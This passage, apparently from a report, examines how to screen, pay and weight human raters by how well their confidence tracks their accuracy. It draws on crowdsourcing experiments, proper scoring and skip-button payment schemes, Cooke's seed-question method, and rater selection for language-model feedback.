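The players probably varied widely in knowledge, and they hadn't had to pass a competence test, so a screened group might do better on the same questions. But the change between easy and hard questions suggests that a requester can't validate raters' confidence on obvious cases and then rely on it for disputed ones.

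### Confidence about AI outputs

Raters probably get less warning of their mistakes when they judge chatbot answers than when they judge search results, database fields, traffic signs or quiz questions. A rater can see that a traffic sign is blurred and that the label may therefore be wrong, but a false sentence from a chatbot can be as clear and fluent as a true one. The first rater of the stroke summary had no such warning, because the sentence about "half of the patients" was easy to read and seemed to agree with the article. Raters who take fluency as a sign of truth would be most confident about the errors that are hardest to see.

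OpenAI's summary project recorded how confident raters were when judging AI outputs. These confidence ratings seem to have been somewhat informative, because low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model. But those raters had passed OpenAI's screen, and no unscreened group rated its confidence on the same summaries. The confidence ratings could have been informative because of the screen, because of the raters' training, or because most people can tell an obvious comparison from a close one.

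To find out whether an accuracy screen selects raters who know when they are wrong, a developer would need to let some candidates who failed it do the work too, as a comparison group. Both groups would judge the same AI outputs, using items whose correct answers had been independently checked, and state their confidence in each judgment. The developer could then compare how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in each group, adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Few developers have a commercial reason to run this test, because it means paying people they have rejected.

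## Screening and paying raters by the accuracy of their confidence

A few methods score how confident people say they are. Researchers have used these methods to admit raters, pay them, and weight each person's answers.

### Admitting raters who can estimate their own score

The researchers who found the Dunning-Kruger pattern among crowdsourcing raters also tried to use it for screening. They first gave 2,000 people on CrowdFlower logic questions at US school levels from grade 5 to grade 12, with 250 people at each level. After 15 questions, each person estimated how many they had got right and how they ranked against the others. Among those who passed three attention checks, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their rank by about 30 percentile points on average, while the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by about four.

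Regression to the mean probably explains part of this gap, especially at the hardest level, where the average score was 29%. The researchers' sample question has four options. If the others did too, guessing would give an average of 25%, so the quarters at that level may differ mainly in luck.

They then proposed admitting only candidates who scored at least 70% on a short test and estimated their own score to within one point. The researchers tried this rule on two tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, and checking car advertisements for damage or mileage that the seller had misreported.

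| | Tweets | Car advertisements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the test | 5 questions | 9 questions |
| Candidates who passed on score | 110 of 300 (37%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| Candidates who also estimated their score to within a point | 70 of 300 (23%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |
| Later accuracy of raters screened on score alone | 79% | 84% |
| Later accuracy of raters screened on both | 93% | 90% |

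The gain on tweets is large, but the two groups reached the work in different ways. Raters screened on both conditions got an email after the test, and 50 of the 70 came back within a week. The comparison group went straight from the test to the work. The researchers acknowledge that people who return for a five-cent job may be more diligent, but they doubt that this explains such a big difference.

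The car trial avoids this problem because all 100 candidates did all of the work. The gain there was nearly six points. The 49 raters who met both conditions were among the 64 who met the first, so the averages imply that the other 15 were right only about 66% of the time. The published figures are not entirely consistent, though, because with these averages the 64 raters' scores must have varied more than the researchers report.

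It is less clear that the rule selected people who could judge their own scores. Passing the tweet test took four or five correct answers out of five, so anyone who passed and claimed five was within a point. The second condition could therefore reject only people who had underestimated themselves, such as someone who got four right and claimed two. Some of the 40 people it rejected may have typed any number to get past the question. Others may have guessed the answers, got lucky, and honestly reported that they expected a low score. Removing both kinds would improve the later work.

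This makes inflated self-reports a bigger problem than the researchers suggest. They warn that candidates may claim a high score to get hired unless requesters tell them that the accuracy of the estimate counts. But under the tweet rule, claiming full marks carried no penalty. On the car test, a candidate who knew the rule could always claim eight out of nine, which is within a point of every passing score. A candidate who passed by lucky guessing and honestly gave a low estimate would lose his place to someone with the same score who exaggerated.

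A requester could discourage bluffing by asking raters for the probability that each answer is correct and scoring that probability with the Brier score, where lower is better. A rater who is 60% sure of an answer expects a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Scoring rules under which honesty gives the best expected result are called proper.

Probabilities for each answer would also show whether a candidate was less confident in the answers they got wrong. An estimate of the total measures only overall calibration, so it couldn't distinguish raters A and B.

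The researchers also looked at whether competence carried over to another task. The people who had answered the logic questions tagged two pictures, and the researchers counted the distinct tags that at least ten people had used. The top quarter produced 31 such tags for a picture of the solar system, compared with the bottom quarter's 18, and 25 for a car engine, compared with 8. The researchers still warn against assuming that competence transfers, and recommend making the entry test from the real task. They didn't test whether accurate self-assessment on one task predicts it on another.

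### Paying raters to skip what they don't know

Raters who earn a fixed amount per item have a reason to guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) add an "I'm not sure" button and a bonus that depends on a few hidden gold questions.

In their example, the task contains three gold questions and the bonus starts at 10 cents. Each correct gold answer doubles the bonus, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. If the bonus stands at $b$ and a rater believes her answer is right with probability $p$, her expected bonus is $2bp$ if she answers and $b$ if she skips. Answering therefore raises her expected bonus only if $p$ is above 50%.

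Suppose a rater answers three gold questions, each with several possible answers, and is 90% sure of one answer, 70% sure of another and 40% sure of the last.

| What she does | Bonus if her answers are right | Chance of that | Expected bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skips all three | 10 cents | 100% | 10.0 cents |
| Answers the 90% question | 20 cents | 90% | 18.0 cents |
| Answers the 90% and 70% questions | 40 cents | 63% | 25.2 cents |
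| Answers all three | 80 cents | 25% | 20.2 cents |

The rater doesn't know which questions are gold, so she has the same reason to skip every question on which she is less than 50% sure.

The general formula, leaving out any fixed minimum payment, is

$$\text{bonus} = B\,T^{G}\prod_{i=1}^{G} a_i, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} 1/T & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 1 & \text{if the rater skips} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

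where $B$ is the largest possible bonus, $G$ is the number of gold questions, and $T$ is the confidence above which the requester wants raters to answer.

Doubling would be useless when raters compare two chatbot responses. A rater who has no idea which is better still has a 50% chance of being right, so she never has a reason to skip. The requester would need a higher threshold. With $T$ at 75%, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 33.75 cents and each right answer raises it by a third, to 45, 60 and then 80 cents.

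Cancelling the whole bonus for one mistake looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme meets two conditions. Raters must always expect to earn most by answering above the threshold and skipping below it. And if every gold answer that a rater attempted was wrong, the rater must get only the minimum payment. They call the second condition "no free lunch". The proof has four steps:

1. A rater whose confidence is exactly $T$ must expect the same pay from answering and skipping, whatever happens on the other gold questions. So $T$ times the pay for a right answer, plus $1-T$ times the pay for a wrong one, equals the pay for a skip.
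2. If a rater gets one gold question wrong and skips all the others, "no free lunch" makes the bonus zero.
3. Suppose the rater answers one of those others instead of skipping it. By step 1, the weighted average of the pay for a right and a wrong answer must still be zero. A bonus can't be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating this for the other questions shows that one wrong answer cancels the bonus, however many right answers accompany it.
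4. If there are no wrong answers, step 1 reduces to $T$ times the pay for a right answer equalling the pay for a skip. Each right answer therefore multiplies the bonus by $1/T$.

A more lenient scheme could add up separate rewards for each gold question, with full pay for a right answer, a share $T$ of it for a skip, and nothing for a wrong answer. This also rewards honesty, but it pays guessers more than the multiplicative scheme does. On two-choice questions with a maximum of 80 cents, a rater who clicks at random would earn on average 40 cents under the additive scheme and 10 cents under the multiplicative one with three gold questions.

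The multiplicative scheme pays even raters who skip every question. With the 75% threshold, they would collect 33.75 cents for no work. Shah and Zhou prove that a requester can't withhold this payment without giving raters who are unsure of every question a reason to guess.

The harshness also limits how many gold questions a task can contain. A rater who is right on 95% of the questions she answers keeps her bonus 86% of the time with three gold questions, but only 36% of the time with 20. With 20 gold questions, a doubling scheme with a maximum of $10 would have to start at about a thousandth of a cent. A rater also loses her bonus if she answers correctly but the answer key is wrong.

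Shah and Zhou tested their schemes on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. In each task, 35 raters worked for ordinary pay per correct answer with no skip button, 35 worked under the skip scheme, and 35 worked under a version with several levels of confidence. Raters under the two new schemes made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and paying them cost the same or less in most tasks.

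Some of that improvement is automatic, because raters can skip the hard questions. A fairer test compared majority votes by 3 to 11 raters on the five multiple-choice tasks, with and without the skip scheme. The scheme usually reduced errors in the final labels, often by half or more. But no group had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the button. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that raters fully understood the payment rule in such short tasks.

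The version with several levels gives the requester a confidence rating for every answer. These multipliers follow their formula for one choice of thresholds:

| Rater's choice | Bonus if right | Bonus if wrong | Pays best when confidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip | unchanged | unchanged | below 50% |
| "Moderately sure" | × 1.25 | × 0.75 | 50% to 75% |
| "Very sure" | × 1.5 | × 0 | above 75% |

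A rater who is 60% sure can expect her bonus to be multiplied by 1.05 on average if she says she is moderately sure, and by 0.9 if she says she is very sure. Unlike asking raters to estimate their total score, this scheme lowers the expected bonus for exaggerating confidence on each item.

### Honest confidence can still be wrong

A payment scheme can encourage raters to report what they believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs accurate. Raters A and B reported the same levels of confidence and got the same score, but only A was right more often when more confident. With the threshold at 75%, both would honestly skip the 30 items on which they were 50% sure, but this would improve the accuracy of only A's remaining answers.

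The scheme would at least pay them differently. If three gold questions resembled the rest of their work, A would earn about 57 cents on average and B about 39. B would earn slightly more, 41 cents, if she ignored her doubts and answered everything, but she has no easy way to discover this. If she learns only the size of her bonus, she may know that it fell to zero but not which answer caused this.

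Shah and Zhou assume that raters know their own confidence, which they describe as an idealisation. When they simulated raters whose true accuracy varied randomly around their stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the skip scheme still improved the labels. Shared overconfidence wouldn't average out as those random errors did. Raters who all misread "halved the risk" would answer confidently, lose their bonuses, and leave the requester with the wrong label.

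A requester could in principle screen raters by their earnings, since raters with informative confidence would earn more over time. The requester would need many small tasks to see the difference, because a bonus that depends on three questions is mostly luck. Earnings also depend on competence, so a rater who is right on 95% of items and never skips would earn more than A, even if she couldn't identify any of her mistakes.

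### Do confidence reports improve the combined labels?

Li and Varshney (2017) conclude in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* that giving confident answers more weight in a vote doesn't help, even when raters report their confidence honestly, and that requesters should offer a skip button without asking for confidence.

In their model, raters sort items into categories by answering several yes-or-no questions. For example, one question about whether a consonant is voiced and another about whether it is aspirated can separate four sounds. Raters may skip questions, and they report their confidence in broad bands. Li and Varshney derive this weight for each rater:

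$$W = \mu^{-n}$$

where $\mu$ is the crowd's average accuracy on the questions it answers, and $n$ is the number of questions the rater answered. If the crowd is right 80% of the time, someone who answers three questions gets a weight of 1.95, and someone who answers one gets 1.25. The confidence bands don't appear in the formula at all.

The result is narrower than the paper's conclusion. The formula maximises the average weight given to the correct category, which isn't the same as minimising the number of wrong decisions. Li and Varshney point out that if raters reported their exact probability $p$ of being right, the best weight would be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as it is for raters of known accuracy. They set this case aside because people can distinguish only about seven levels of confidence.

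But confidence bands can also be informative. Suppose one rater puts an answer in a band where people are right 95% of the time, and two others choose the opposite answer in a band where people are right 55% of the time. If the raters' errors are independent and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the confident rater has about a 93% chance of being right, so a simple majority vote would usually choose the wrong answer.

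Li and Varshney also simulated 20 raters and tried to estimate the crowd's average accuracy from their confidence ratings. Gold questions gave better estimates overall. With four bands, the estimate from confidence could never exceed 87.5%, the middle of the top band, even when the crowd was nearly perfect. But the choice of estimate made little difference to the accuracy of the final labels. All of this is theory and simulation, and it assumes that raters are honest and know how accurate they are.

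The requester can use gold questions to measure how often raters are right at each level of confidence, and set the weights from that. Rater A's sure answers would get a weight of about 3.1 and his doubtful ones a weight close to zero. All of B's answers would get 1.4, so ignoring her confidence loses nothing. The accuracy figures from Samimi and colleagues' experiment on relevance judgments would justify giving very confident answers about 2.2 times the weight of those at the second-lowest level. Assuming the weights without measuring accuracy is riskier, as the television quiz data showed.

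### Cooke's seed questions

Risk analysts have been weighting people by their calibration for longer. Cooke published his Classical Model in 1991 for questions that existing data can't settle, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't.

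Seed questions resemble gold questions, but experts can pass them without knowing the exact answer. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which describes a project on foodborne disease, experts should be able to give ranges that contain most of the true values. For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

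These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. For a calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst compares these shares, $p_k$, with the shares that actually occurred, $s_k$, over $N$ seed questions:

$$2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

A statistical test converts this number into a calibration score. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this far from the expected one. The table shows three invented experts who each answer 20 seed questions.

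| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | What happened | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | The ranges were as wide as they should be | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 7, 3 | The ranges were slightly too narrow, or the expert was unlucky | 0.27 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Half of the true values fell outside the ranges | 0.0001 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how narrow each expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

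The weights can be very unequal. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and then estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Only two, both surgical residents, had calibration scores above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. They were also more optimistic than the others. The panel's estimates for the different patients ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights.

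Cooke's method doesn't rely on experts' opinions of themselves. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* describes a panel on sea-level rise whose members rated their own expertise. The analysts left those ratings out and weighted members by their performance on the seed questions.

The calibration score, like an estimate of a total, can miss errors that cancel out. An expert whose ranges are too wide on half of the questions and too narrow on the other half can still get the ideal 1, 9, 9, 1. Multiplying the two scores compensates for this slightly, because people who know which questions they can answer precisely can narrow those ranges without losing calibration.

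Measuring overall calibration takes fewer questions than measuring metacognitive sensitivity. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's suggestion that Cooke's method probably needs more than ten seed questions.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect expertise. Cooke and Goossens found that teachers at a technical training institution did better than its students on both scores when the questions were technical. In other studies, they compared performance weights with equal weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged the results by Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. This favours Cooke's method and doesn't show how well it would do on new questions.

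*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on a panel of different language models instead of human experts, using ordinary accuracy as the measure. The models answered exam questions in many subjects. Cooke's weights gave 85.9% accuracy with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty, while weights based only on each model's accuracy stayed at about 85.1%. Calibration therefore captured information that accuracy scores missed, but the gain was only about two points, and human raters may behave differently.

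Seed questions also need to be reasonably independent. Calleo shows that when the answers share a cause, as they might for questions about the same economic indicator in neighbouring regions, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look bad on all of them. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depend on how he models the links between questions.

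A developer adapting the method for RLHF would ask for a probability on each comparison instead of a range. Dependence between questions would still be a problem. If ten medical gold questions all require understanding the difference between relative and absolute risk, a rater who misunderstands that difference could confidently miss all ten, even if his confidence is accurate across medical questions in general. Another rater could look excellent merely because she understands it.

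### Reading confidence in somebody else's text

Some projects collect confidence ratings without testing how well raters judge their own accuracy. In 2024, a team trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to attach confidence levels to its claims, for example by giving a date with "75% confidence". The team then hired raters to check whether readers could get useful probabilities from the text.

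The raters read a trivia question, its correct answer and a paragraph by the model. They reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its main answer, and whether that answer was right. Their instructions were to take the paragraph literally and set aside their own knowledge.

In the first round of screening, 117 candidates worked on one question with three paragraphs, and 32 gave the expected responses. Those 32 took a test lasting about an hour, and the team gave the main work to the best 15.

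A candidate could pass by reading "75%" and writing down 75%, even if she was certain the model was wrong. The test measured careful reading and willingness to follow instructions. Rater B could do very well on it because it did not measure whether she knew when her own answers were likely to be wrong.

Even for reading, the test predicted later work imperfectly. Five raters had perfect results on the hour-long test, but their agreement with labels from another language model, Claude 2.0, later fell below a kappa of 0.40. The team stopped working with them and removed their labels. The raters may have become careless or had trouble with paragraphs that were less clear than the test examples. The team had chosen unambiguous examples for both tests, while the real work also included vague phrases such as "fairly certain".
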